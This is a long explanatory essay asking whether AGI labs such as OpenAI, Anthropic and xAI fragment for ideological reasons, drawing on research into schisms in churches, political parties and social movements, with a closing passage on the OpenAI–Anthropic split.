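# Why ideologically committed AGI projects fragment rather than coordinate

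## The organisations, the claim and what would count against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. About half a dozen well-funded organisations aim to build AGI or something close to it. Most had founders who feared what would happen if someone else built it first, and several were started by people who left an earlier project whose founders had the same fear. The field has therefore kept gaining competitors, even though many people in it warn about a race.

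One possible explanation comes from sociological research on churches, political parties and social movements, whose members also split over first principles, refuse to reunite and quarrel most with the groups nearest to them. A simpler rival explanation is that people in every industry fall out over power, credit and money, skilled staff change employers, and anyone who starts a company needs a good reason to give for it.

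### The main projects

- 2010, DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early investors, according to a trade-press timeline, R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Google bought the lab in 2014 and later combined it with Google Brain, its other AI research group, to form what is now Google DeepMind.
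- 2015, OpenAI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. The research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted.
- 2021, Anthropic. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both vice-presidents at OpenAI, founded it with other OpenAI staff. Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind, led the $124 million funding round that Anthropic (2021) announced that May.
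- 2023, xAI. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. He recruited people who had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Tesla and the research arms of Google and Microsoft, the Washington Examiner reported.
- 2024, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever set it up within weeks of leaving OpenAI, by the account in Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Its stated plan is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, before selling anything.
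- 2025, Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced it with a group drawn heavily from the people who had refined OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) mapped about 60 people and 40 organisations and found more moves into and out of OpenAI than any other organisation. New organisations are still forming. David Silver, a prominent DeepMind researcher, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

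Some of the six projects fit the type better than others. In its first announcement, Anthropic promised "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and did not use the term AGI. Musk gave xAI the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe", as McBride (2023) reported. Thinking Machines is the weakest fit, because what its founders most visibly shared was a technical speciality.

### Terms

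OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan compare this with Google's definition, which concerns "most cognitive tasks". They also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits, so a company can gain or lose money by announcing that AGI has arrived. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, avoids the term and talks of "transformative AI", which he would consider achieved once AI could be hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without being recognised as AI.

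AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The second problem is called alignment. A safety group is an organisation or network, inside or outside a lab, whose main aim is to reduce these dangers.

The members of an ideologically committed organisation share a belief about what must be done and why, and treat it as more binding than pay or position. Whether AGI projects fit this description is debatable. The headline of NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), about a journalist's history of the field, openly compares the pursuit to religion, but such comparisons are easy to make. Interviews are firmer evidence. Lab employees quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that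 "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading labs. More sceptical interviewees replied that the labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Both may well be right, and nobody can separate conviction from salesmanship by reading a mission statement alone.

A faction is an organised group inside an organisation that contests its direction. A schism occurs when a faction leaves and founds a separate organisation, called a splinter organisation, that claims the original purpose. Steady attrition is not a schism, even when everyone leaves for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained, but that it was not "a coordinated thing", just people "individually giving up". A spin-off is any firm founded by former employees of another firm in the same industry,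 whatever their reason for leaving, so not every spin-off is a splinter organisation.

Coordination means separate organisations adjusting their conduct to one another by agreement. It ranges from sharing tests, to slowing down together, to a full merger.

### Why another lab is a puzzle

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Another competitor should make that danger worse, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why with an economic model. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of a catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative,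 but the firms keep racing.

A founder can reply that without a careful newcomer, someone untrustworthy will win the race, and that the chance of preventing this could justify adding a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find that entry by a cautious public body can sometimes improve matters. A private founder who expects to be the careful one is claiming a similar exception for a company that must also raise money and sell products.

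But any group can make this argument. The web designer Jim Nielsen jokes in *How AI Labs Proliferate* that there are 14 competing labs, a group decides that it can't trust any of them with superintelligence and must build its own, and soon there are 15. Fletcher and Khan make a similar point about Anthropic, whose success sped up the product race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

The fear also persists once people work for rival firms. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the danger at more than 10% within a decade and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Axios described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI in the same weeks over how fast the race could safely go. Agreement about the danger is evidently not enough to bring the organisations together.

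### Five predictions and their rivals

The sociological claim is that shared belief helps to cause the fragmentation. When membership depends on shared belief, a change of course looks like a betrayal, and so does compromising with the people responsible for it. Those who leave must then explain why the old organisation can no longer be trusted to pursue their shared purpose. The organisation most like theirs becomes the most threatening, because it claims the same purpose and appeals to the same recruits.

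The rival explanation does not depend on any of this. In the version Business Insider gave in 2024, the race attracts big personalities who clash, and venture capitalists are ready to give large sums to whoever leaves. The two explanations predict different things on five points.

| Point | If shared belief drives fragmentation | If power, credit, money and job mobility drive it |
|---|---|---|
| When splits happen | After a decision that a faction sees as betraying the founding purpose | After a lost fight for control, or when outside money becomes available |
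| How founders justify a new lab | By distrust of a particular existing lab | By a technical idea, a market or a wish for independence; distrust is a recruiting line |
| Mergers | They fail even where the stated purpose favours them and the terms are good | They succeed or fail on price and control |
| Hostility | Strongest towards the closest relative in belief and ancestry | Strongest towards the closest competitor for customers, staff and funds |
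| Cooperation | It takes an outside threat; shared belief is not enough | It follows mutual advantage, with or without a threat |

Timing is hard to use as evidence because the decisions that look like betrayals at an AI lab are often large commercial deals, which also shift power and money. According to R&D World, Musk testified that his "tipping point" was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion. He incorporated xAI two months later, but either an aggrieved believer or an ambitious competitor might have acted then. A run of departures motivated by money, with no quarrel over purpose, would count against the sociological claim. There is a little evidence of this at Thinking Machines, where three of the founding group went back to OpenAI together in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told Fortune (2026) that the departures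 "have more to do with money than otherwise".

The prediction about justification fails if founders mostly leave without accusing anyone. According to a person familiar with his thinking, Silver wanted to recover the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI", which isn't a complaint about Google's trustworthiness. A few founders like him weaken the claim only slightly, but they would weaken it seriously if they were typical of AGI projects. Private messages from before a departure are better evidence than launch statements, because a founder can start using the language of distrust later to help with hiring.

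OpenAI's charter contains a merge-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer include this promise. A merger on the clause's terms would have been strong evidence against the sociological claim. The absence of one is only weak evidence for the claim, because profit-seeking rivals would also stay apart. Evidence of why any merger talks failed would be more useful. Google's combination of DeepMind and Google Brain is weak evidence either way, since one owner controlled both.

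OpenAI and Anthropic are an obvious pair for testing the prediction about hostility, but hostility between them fits both accounts. Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, and the two are also close commercial rivals, with annualised revenues of about $19 billion and $25 billion respectively in early March 2026, according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). Comparisons that separate kinship from competition are more informative. If Anthropic's leaders attacked Google, a big competitor with more distant ties to Anthropic, as harshly as they attack OpenAI, the sociological prediction would be wrong.

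There is already some evidence against the prediction about cooperation. Goldman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have at times run safety evaluations of each other's models before release. Unless an outside threat pushed them into it, the prediction is too strong. Commercial interests can also quickly override hostility. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "evil"; in May his company SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, agreed to lease Anthropic an entire data centre. The lease was a commercial deal rather than coordination on safety, but the rival explanation accounts for it more easily. Cooperation would still be difficult under the rival explanation, though. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the labs as private companies with an incentive to beat one another, which can distort the case for spending on safety at all.

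### Limits of the evidence

Six foundings are a small sample, and they are far from independent. Former OpenAI staff founded three of the later labs, and a former OpenAI co-chair founded a fourth. If OpenAI's leadership was unusually divisive or its corporate structure unusually unstable, that alone could produce most of the pattern.

The choice of cases also favours the sociological claim. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French lab Mistral AI in 2023, and Fletcher and Khan treat it as a partial counterexample to the OpenAI-centred story. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's chatbots, left Google to start Character.AI and returned in a deal worth more than $2 billion. He then moved to OpenAI in June 2026, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported. A list of labs with dramatic origins leaves out careers like his, and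 there may be many.

Founders mostly explain themselves after the fact, when they have investors to reassure and staff to recruit. Their published documents can also change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's 2015 announcement the day it came out, including a call for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review quoted the same words that week. In 2026, the phrase on OpenAI's own page was "as possible". The change may be trivial, but it drops "safely", the word most relevant to how central safety was at the start.

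Much of the rest comes from people with a stake in the answer. Musk gave his account of why he helped to create OpenAI, and of how it went wrong, as a plaintiff whose lawyers sought up to $150 billion in damages. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, contradicted him on the stand and said that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company. Amodei and Altman also have a stake in what they say about each other, because they are competitors. Sources differ even on small facts, such as how many people left OpenAI to start Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted eleven, Fletcher and Khan name eight and R&D World counts seven co-founders, partly because early employees are not necessarily founders.

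Evidence deserves more weight when it is a paper written before a quarrel began, an admission that hurts the person making it, or a choice that cost someone money. Musk's admission under oath that xAI had "partly" trained its model on OpenAI's output therefore deserves more weight than his explanation of why he founded xAI, because the admission hurts him.

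## What research on churches, parties and movements shows about why groups split

There are too few AGI projects to show which conditions make a schism likely. Churches, protest groups and nationalist organisations are far more numerous, and researchers have compared those that split with those that stayed whole. Almost all of them had members who disagreed about something they considered fundamental, yet in most years nobody left to found a rival. Much of the research therefore tries to explain why only a few disagreements end in schism. The explanations have more to do with authority and organisation than with doctrine, although belief always plays some part.

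### Size, age and tolerance in American churches

Most new Protestant denominations in the United States form when existing ones split or merge. H. Richard Niebuhr, whose 1929 book founded the sociological study of the subject, traced their variety to divisions of race, class and region. Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow were the first to test explanations of schism statistically, in *Exploring the Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1988), which covered 1890 to 1980. They counted a schism only when those who left formed a new denomination. They found that larger denominations were more likely to split, and called membership "the most powerful single predictor of schism" (quoted in Karacuka and Leroch, *Denominational Schism*, 2005). Baptists, Lutherans, Methodists and Presbyterians split at similar rates, and they concluded that theology was unimportant.

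Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining schism in American protestant denominations, 1890-1990*, extended this work to 178 denominations from the same four families, each with at least 1,000 members at some point. They used event-history analysis, which follows each denomination year by year and estimates how the rate of schism changes with the denomination's circumstances. Because the analysis includes years without a schism, it can show whether a trait such as large size is more common before schisms than at other times.

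Sutton and Chaves found 68 schisms in a hundred years, so the average denomination had a less than 1% chance of splitting in any given year. Larger denominations again split more often. In the final model, a denomination ten times as large as another had about 2.7 times its rate of schism. Nobody is sure why. Larger churches may contain more kinds of people, or their leaders may find it harder to control distant congregations, and Sutton and Chaves could not separate these two explanations. Karacuka and Leroch suggest an economic explanation. People in a small group know whom they can trust, so members of a group that has grown anonymous may gain by dividing it.

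The rate of schism also varied with age. It was about five times as high one year after a founding or merger as one year after a schism. The gap closed within 15 to 20 years, roughly the time it takes one generation of members to replace another. Sutton and Chaves attribute the high early rate to resistance to consolidation, because a new national body asks local congregations for money and obedience that they did not previously owe. A schism makes another less likely at first because it separates the quarrelling parties and makes leaders wary of further controversial projects.

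The evidence on mergers is weaker than this account suggests. Sutton and Chaves grouped mergers with foundings because they found no statistically significant difference between the two. Their separate estimates for mergers suggested the opposite pattern, in which the rate of schism fell just after a merger and rose later, but they were too imprecise to support either view. The figures do support the claim that newly founded denominations are fragile and that recently divided ones are less so for a while.

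Many other plausible causes had no detectable effect, including the money and members available to Protestant churches generally, recent wars, immigration, schisms in other denominations and the growth of central offices. Wars and immigration are crude measures of cultural conflict, though. Formal church government made no difference either, but the sample left out the most centralised churches, such as the Catholic and Episcopal ones.

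The most obvious doctrinal explanation had little support. The four families still split at similar rates, and none of the 68 schisms produced a denomination in a different family. Methodists who left, for example, still called themselves Methodists. But denominations that belonged to the National Council of Churches or its predecessor, a liberal federation, had a rate of schism about 70% lower than others of the same size and history. The 1988 study had found a similar effect but had treated any denomination that ever joined as a lifelong member, which Sutton and Chaves corrected with yearly records. They found no such effect for two conservative federations, and concluded that a religious commitment to tolerating disagreement protected the liberal churches. This conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because most of the conservative federations' members were outside the sample.

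### When leaders cannot make a decision stick

Sutton and Chaves illustrate their argument with the Methodists, who had disagreed about slavery since they organised as a church in 1784. A compromise of 1816 allowed church officials to own slaves in states where the law barred owners from freeing them. It held until 1844, when the national conference moved against a southern bishop who lived in such a state and had acquired slaves by inheritance and marriage. The southern delegates left and formed their own church. The disagreement was sixty years old by then, but the conference's attempt to settle it for everyone was new.

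*Ministering at the Altar of Slavery* (George, 2023) makes the bishop's case look less like the origin of the split. It describes how abolitionists had already spent years petitioning the conference, and some had left in 1841 to start the Wesleyan Methodist Church. Southerners had once asked the church only to tolerate slavery, but now wanted it to approve. The leaders who met in 1844 expected a schism whatever they decided. The old compromise failed partly because convictions on both sides had hardened.

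George compared four national denominations to find out why slavery divided some and not others. The Methodists and Baptists split in the 1840s, while the Episcopalians and Disciples of Christ did not. Each church that split had the same formal government as one that did not. Methodists and Episcopalians both had bishops, and Baptists and Disciples both left congregations formally independent. Earlier scholars had expected abolitionism, and so conflict, in churches whose theology urged them to redeem society rather than concentrate on individual salvation. But those scholars had classified the Methodists and Baptists as churches that looked to the next world.

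Leaders in all four churches tried to suppress the argument over slavery, but George found that their power to do so differed. Methodist bishops made silence about slavery a condition of keeping church office, but delegates could still bring petitions to the national conference, and the bishops answered to that conference. The Baptists' missionary boards refused to reappoint a prominent abolitionist but had no authority over congregations. Episcopal bishops had more control. After a mob wrecked the church of Peter Williams, a Black abolitionist priest, in 1834, his bishop told him to resign from the American Anti-Slavery Society and publish his resignation.

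Four cases cannot prove a general rule, and the pairs did not match closely in how many of their congregations were in slaveholding states. But the comparison helps explain the statistics. Sutton and Chaves blame schism on attempts to strengthen central authority, while George blames it on authority that was too weak. Both can be right if the danger comes from leaders who try to settle a dispute for everyone but lack the power to enforce the result. George's comparison also suggests why formal government did not predict schism in the larger sample, since two churches can both have bishops but give them very different powers. Nor does the absence of a schism prove harmony, since the Episcopalians stayed together partly by silencing people like Williams.

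### Rival leaders in nationalist movements

Political organisations split more often than churches, at least where the politics are violent. In *Why Split?*, Asal, Brown and Dalton (2012) studied 112 organisations in the Middle East that claimed to represent an ethnic group. These ranged from electoral parties to armed movements, and the data covered 1980 to 2004. They found 52 splits in 1,649 observations, each covering one organisation in one year. Most of the organisations never split, but the Iraqi Communist Party split in five different years.

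The clearest warning sign was competition for control among an organisation's leaders. A typical organisation without it had about a 2.5% chance of splitting in a given year, compared with 11.4% if its leaders had been competing the year before. The use of violence raised the chance to about 6%, and the two together raised it to about 24%. When Asal and colleagues looked only at each organisation's first split, competition among leaders was the only factor that still had a significant effect, raising the chance from 1.3% to 4.3%.

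Leaders who are fighting for control are already partway to a split, so the finding is better evidence about the last stage of a split than about how it began. A dispute over principle may have set the leaders against one another, but the study had no measure of belief to test this. The study describes its analysis as exploratory.

Rival factions do not always break an organisation up, either. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party had organised factions for decades, and according to research cited by Asal and colleagues, these factions widened the party's support and bargained over cabinet posts. Factions may stay in a governing party because it has posts to share out, while a movement that can offer only one strategy and one leader has less to bargain with.

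Many splinter organisations also fail. The Islamic National Front broke away from Hamas in 1995 because it accepted the Oslo peace accords, acted for a time as a go-between and disappeared after 1999. The Palestine Liberation Front split over Syria's intervention in Lebanon and reunited in 1989. The data leave out organisations that lasted less than three years, and any list of famous AGI projects similarly leaves out short-lived ones.

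The number of splits is a poor guide to how divided a movement is. In *A Plague of Initials*, Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour (2012) measure fragmentation by the number of organisations, the strength of the institutions that connect them and how evenly power is spread among them. They count an organisation as separate if it has its own leadership and structure and answers to no higher command. They leave umbrella bodies out of this count and include them in the measure of institutional ties. They do not include fighting between organisations in their definition, because a fragmented movement can be peaceful.

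Bakke and colleagues devised the scheme for civil wars but expect it to be useful for any movement that acts for a collective interest. They argue that every organisation in such a movement is in a "dual contest", pursuing the common cause while competing with its allies for private advantage. By their definition, founding another AGI lab increases fragmentation in only one respect, the number of organisations. If the labs also built a joint body with real authority over testing, the field could have more members and still be less fragmented than before. Five equally powerful labs would be more fragmented than one dominant lab and four small ones.

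### Demanding organisations and loose ones

Some organisations may be built in a way that produces factions. Zald and Ash (1966) argued that a movement organisation's path depends on public sentiment, its relations with other groups, its successes and failures, and its own tendency to split. They rejected early theorists' view that such organisations inevitably become cautious with age and put their own survival ahead of their goals.

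*Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) summarises Zald and Ash's best-known idea about splits, a distinction between inclusive and exclusive organisations. An inclusive organisation asks little of new members and lets them belong to other groups. An exclusive one puts recruits through a long trial, takes up much of their time and expects them to accept its principles and leaders. Zald and Ash thought inclusive organisations were resistant to splits and exclusive ones prone to them. An unhappy member of an inclusive group can stay while putting more effort into another group, but an unhappy member of an exclusive group has to submit, fight or leave.

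Zald and Ash drew this proposition from existing accounts of established national organisations, not from a statistical test. The low rate of schism among liberal churches independently supports it, since those churches also made room for dissent. However, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson's study of 53 protest groups, found that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were the best at avoiding schism, according to Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a leading American anti-war organisation of the 1960s, had the opposite structure. It encouraged all members to take part in decisions, and as it grew it had no good way of handling their differences.

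In these findings, exclusive membership encourages factions and strong hierarchy contains them, but groups often have both. *Politics of schism*, a study of a British Trotskyist party, suggests that a group must draw a distinct boundary around itself before its leaders can impose a complex hierarchy on its members. A strict organisation may therefore look very stable while its leaders agree but break up quickly once they disagree.

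Belief can also encourage people to leave more directly. In explaining why movement groups divide, Gerlach (2001) first notes that a movement's ideology often includes a belief in personal power. People who believe that individuals can and must change the world need little persuading to act without their old organisation, so a split may come from a conviction that both sides share. Founders of AGI projects plainly think a small group can do a lot, and this may contribute to splits as much as any of their disagreements.

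### Pressure and money from outside

Gamson's work treated factionalism mainly as a failure of internal management. Deborah Balser's *The Impact of Environmental Factors on Factionalism and Schism in Social Movement Organizations* (1997) examined external causes. It compared SDS, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee of the civil rights movement, the American Federation of Labor and the radical environmental group Earth First!, and found that access to political power, repression, resources and relations with other organisations all affected internal disputes. As SDS's chances of influencing policy shrank, for example, one wing became more willing to use violence, while another argued that throwing rocks at the police would only lose public support. The group had to choose, and its members could no longer live with their differences as they had before.

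Balser's cases were all organisations that splintered, so they show how outside pressure contributes to internal disputes but not how often organisations survive the same pressure intact. In larger studies, Asal and colleagues found no significant effect from state violence or an organisation's legal status, and Sutton and Chaves found none from wars or economic conditions. Both sets of results may hold if pressure matters only where an organisation is already weak. *Exit, voice, and Islamic activism* takes this approach to explain why a group left Egypt's Muslim Brothers in 1996 to form the Wasat party. It attributes the timing of the split to heavy state repression combined with the condition of the organisation itself. Most other accounts stress ideological differences, which cannot explain why the split happened in 1996 and not earlier.

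Movements can also split when they are doing well. When a movement is popular and money is coming in, Kretschmer argues, members have less reason to settle their differences, because there is enough support for a second organisation. Growth also brings in newcomers who do not share the founders' personal ties or their way of making decisions. Victory can divide a movement too, because a campaign that has won its main demand must choose another, and members may then discover that they had different goals all along. Competition between allied organisations for members and publicity adds to the strain.

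Sutton and Chaves found no such link between resources and schism in churches. They argue that a church schism does not need new resources, because the congregations that leave already have members and income, which they transfer from one national body to another. This matters for the comparison with AI because a splinter group that must start with nothing depends much more on what outsiders will pay for.

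### When conflict helps

Ghaziani and Kretschmer argue that researchers have often treated infighting, factionalism and schism as one thing. Infighting is open disagreement among people who share a cause, for example about tactics, leaders or what the group stands for. It comes before factionalism and schism but does not have to lead to either. Gamson, who was very pessimistic about internal conflict, measured it only by formal schism, so his results cannot show how ordinary arguments affect a group.

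Later researchers found that some arguments are useful. Organisers of the lesbian and gay marches on Washington fought at length over whether the marches' titles should mention bisexual and transgender people. The titles affected fundraising, demands and the choice of speakers, and the argument forced the organisers to decide whom the movement was for. Disputes can also expose neglected problems that an apparent consensus may allow to get worse. Members seem to need an accepted way of reaching a decision afterwards. A small group whose members trust one another can decide by consensus, but a large one usually needs formal rules, and changing from one method to the other can itself cause a fight.

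Even a schism can benefit a movement as a whole. In Texas, moderate feminists gained access to politicians partly because their proposals looked modest beside the radicals'. Gerlach (1971) argued more generally that the division of groups such as SDS could be a form of growth, and that commentators were wrong to read it as a sign of death. But schisms do not always help. Feminists divided over pornography in the 1980s and 1990s stayed on the sidelines of the policy debate, and religious conservatives took the lead.

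These benefits apply less well to AGI projects. A second protest group can recruit people whom the first one puts off, and it usually does the cause no harm. A second AGI lab may also bring in new people and methods, but it adds a competitor to a race that its founders consider dangerous. If staff can instead challenge a decision without leaving, their employer may learn something and the number of competitors stays the same.

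### Does belief cause splits or only describe them?

The studies largely agree that disagreement about principles cannot by itself explain when a group splits, because such disagreement is far more common than schism and often much older than the schism it eventually produces. Sutton and Chaves go further and write that schisms are generally conflicts over how far a national organisation's authority extends, and so cannot be reduced to theological disagreement.

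Some histories suggest that the stated disagreement was not the main reason for a split. Bakke and colleagues describe the Corsican nationalist movement, where clan ties and struggles between leaders did as much to multiply organisations as any declared difference over aims or tactics. *Splitting to Survive* lists personality clashes, changes of strategy and peace settlements among the reasons terrorist organisations split.

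The American women's movement gives reason to doubt the explanations groups offer for splitting. In the early years of the National Organization for Women, conservative members from Ohio left because it had decided to support abortion rights, and they founded the Women's Equity Action League. Ghaziani and Kretschmer note that the League came to support abortion rights too a few years later. The founders may have been sincere and later changed their minds, but the two organisations stayed separate even after the disagreement that had justified the split disappeared.

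These studies don't show that belief is only a pretext, because their measures of belief are thin. Sutton and Chaves used denominational families and membership of federations, George tested one broad distinction between types of theology, and Asal and colleagues had no measure of it. None of them could measure how strongly members felt, or how far apart two factions had moved by the year they split. Psychologists have tried to fill this gap with models of how members come to feel that their group has betrayed its identity and then leave. Belief also matters a good deal in George's evidence, because without committed abolitionists, church leaders would have had nothing to suppress and slaveholders would have had no reason to threaten to leave.

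A more serious limitation here is that nearly every organisation in the samples depended on shared belief or identity. Researchers can say which committed organisations split, but not whether they split more than others, because the samples included no ordinary businesses for comparison. Sutton and Chaves suspect that their argument about consolidation applies especially to parties, unions and movements, which depend on their members' voluntary commitment, but they did not test this.

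The most defensible reading is that people get their grievances and some of their willingness to leave from their beliefs, while structure determines which grievances lead to a new organisation. The sociological explanation of AGI projects needs a stronger claim than this. The research links belief to fragmentation mainly for beliefs that make compromise and dissent unacceptable.

### How far AGI projects fit

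An AGI project is exclusive in some ways. Researchers normally cannot work for two competing labs at once, and leaders who say that the future of humanity depends on their lab's success are asking for more than ordinary loyalty. But nobody has to profess a doctrine to be hired, and many employees presumably come for the salary or the technical problems. The idea of an exclusive organization fits founders and early safety staff best. If Zald and Ash were right, schisms should start among small groups of senior people who joined because of the purpose, which is consistent with how Anthropic began.

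Authority has also been open to dispute, most obviously at OpenAI. Its first co-chairs, Musk and Altman, ended up in court over its purpose. The 2018 charter also gave staff written promises to judge their leaders by, much as a creed gives a congregation grounds for accusing its bishops. In Asal and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had competing leaders early on, and the church data suggest that the early years are risky anyway.

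Among churches, a schism tends to make another less likely for some years because it removes dissenters and teaches leaders caution. OpenAI fits this finding poorly, since Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab were both founded within about four years of Anthropic. These later foundings may not have been schisms in the strict sense, and Thinking Machines probably was not one. OpenAI may also have grown and changed so quickly that the first departure settled very little. A single organisation cannot overturn an average, but this case is a reason not to apply the church results mechanically.

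Labs differ most from churches in their dependence on outside money. Unlike a departing congregation, researchers who leave a lab take little except their knowledge, leaving behind the computers, trained models and customers. Competing with the largest labs now takes billions of dollars, far more than Anthropic raised in its first round. Investors therefore influence which disagreements lead to new organisations, and they have their own reasons for backing a departing team. Kretschmer's point about plentiful resources should apply more strongly to AI labs than to the peace groups she wrote about.

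Employment can either discourage or encourage a split. An employee who disagrees with a decision may stay for the salary, which a volunteer would not have to consider, and a company can dismiss a critic more easily than a church can expel a congregation. But a well-known AI researcher can find another job quickly, while clergy seldom move between denominations, so a hostile bishop could end a career. The threats that kept Episcopal abolitionists quiet would be much less effective in a lab whose rivals want to hire its critics.

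The need for capital may also explain why people with strong beliefs so often leave without causing a schism. The safety staff who Kokotajlo said left OpenAI one at a time shared a grievance about how the company was preparing for AGI. Church members with a similar complaint could have started a new congregation with little more than a rented hall.

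## How the dispute inside OpenAI produced Anthropic

Research on large numbers of churches and movements can show when a split is likely, but not how a particular member goes from objecting to a decision to founding a rival organisation. An economist and several social psychologists have described that process step by step. OpenAI is a good case to try their models on, because journalists have obtained emails and memos its leaders wrote before Anthropic existed.

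### From objecting to leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or complain and press for change ("voice"). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But where leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain, and the first to go may be those who cared most and would have argued hardest.

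In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty delays exit. Loyal members stay longer than their own interests would suggest and use the time to argue, often keeping the threat of leaving as a last resort. Hirschman also noticed that leaving does not always free people from the problem. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools, so they have a reason to keep pushing for improvement from outside. A researcher who thinks a badly run AGI lab will endanger everyone is in the same position after resigning.

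Hirschman said less about why members decide that an organisation has gone wrong. In *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, Sani and Reicher studied this question in the Church of England, whose governing body voted in 1992 to ordain women as priests. An influential theory in social psychology held that people who identify with the same group should move towards agreement. Sani and Reicher combined it with research on how people argue about what a group stands for. If two factions disagree about what defines the Church, their shared attachment to it gives them more to fight over.

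*Should we stay or should we go?*, by Sani and John Todman, turned this idea into a sequence that a survey could test:

1. Members think that a proposed new norm would fundamentally change a central part of the group's identity.
2. They come to believe that the change has subverted this identity, so that the group is no longer really itself.
3. This belief makes them feel that they cannot voice dissent. It also makes the group seem less like a single unit, a quality psychologists call entitativity.
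4. Both feelings make them more inclined to break away.

Sani and Todman tested the sequence on 211 Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women. Because all of them disliked the same decision, the survey could show what distinguished those who were ready to leave from the rest. The answers fitted the predicted sequence. Officials who saw the ordination of women as a fundamental change tended to believe that the Church had lost its identity. Those who believed this tended to feel unheard and no longer part of one body, and these feelings strengthened their wish to leave.

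The officials reported intentions, though, and many people who intend to leave an institution never do. The causation may also run partly the other way, since someone who has already decided to leave may find it easy to believe that nobody would have listened.

Hirschman treated voice as something an organisation can offer or withhold, while Sani and Todman measured whether members felt they had it. A sense of betrayal alone can make a member feel unheard, possibly even in an organisation that has often given way to them. The difference matters at OpenAI because Dario Amodei won many of his arguments there and still left.

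### Three accounts of the quarrel

Most of the public evidence comes from three long articles published in 2026. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies, and people close to their leaders, for a March article in The Wall Street Journal that To Vima republished. In April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article in The New Yorker about whether Altman can be trusted, which they discussed in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). In September, Kevin Roose published an account in The Atlantic based on research for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, including more than 150 interviews and unpublished emails and chat logs. Long Yue's (龙玥) *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and QbitAI's (量子位) *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) report his findings in detail in Chinese.

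The three accounts overlap a good deal but emphasize different things. Farrow and Marantz concentrate on Altman's honesty, and Roose on how Amodei lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Hagey and Jin give more space to power and credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds personal slights and power struggles in Hagey and Jin's article, along with plenty of support for the founders' own explanation that OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough.

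Witnesses gave these accounts while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so documents from before the split deserve more weight than their recollections.

The table below classifies the main steps in the dispute. "Belief" means disagreement about what OpenAI was for or who should control AGI. "Trust" means doubt that colleagues would behave decently, tell the truth and keep promises. "Power and credit" covers rank, control of projects and staff, and recognition.

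| When | What happened | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI dismissed 10–20% of its staff | Trust |
| Late 2017 | Leaders discussed raising money from governments in return for AGI | Belief |
| 2018 | Altman made promises that Amodei thought incompatible | Trust, over a question of power |
| About 2018–19 | The Amodeis kept Greg Brockman off the language-model project | Power and credit |
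| 2019–20 | Amodei decided that Altman had misled him about Microsoft and GPT-3 | Trust, over questions of belief |
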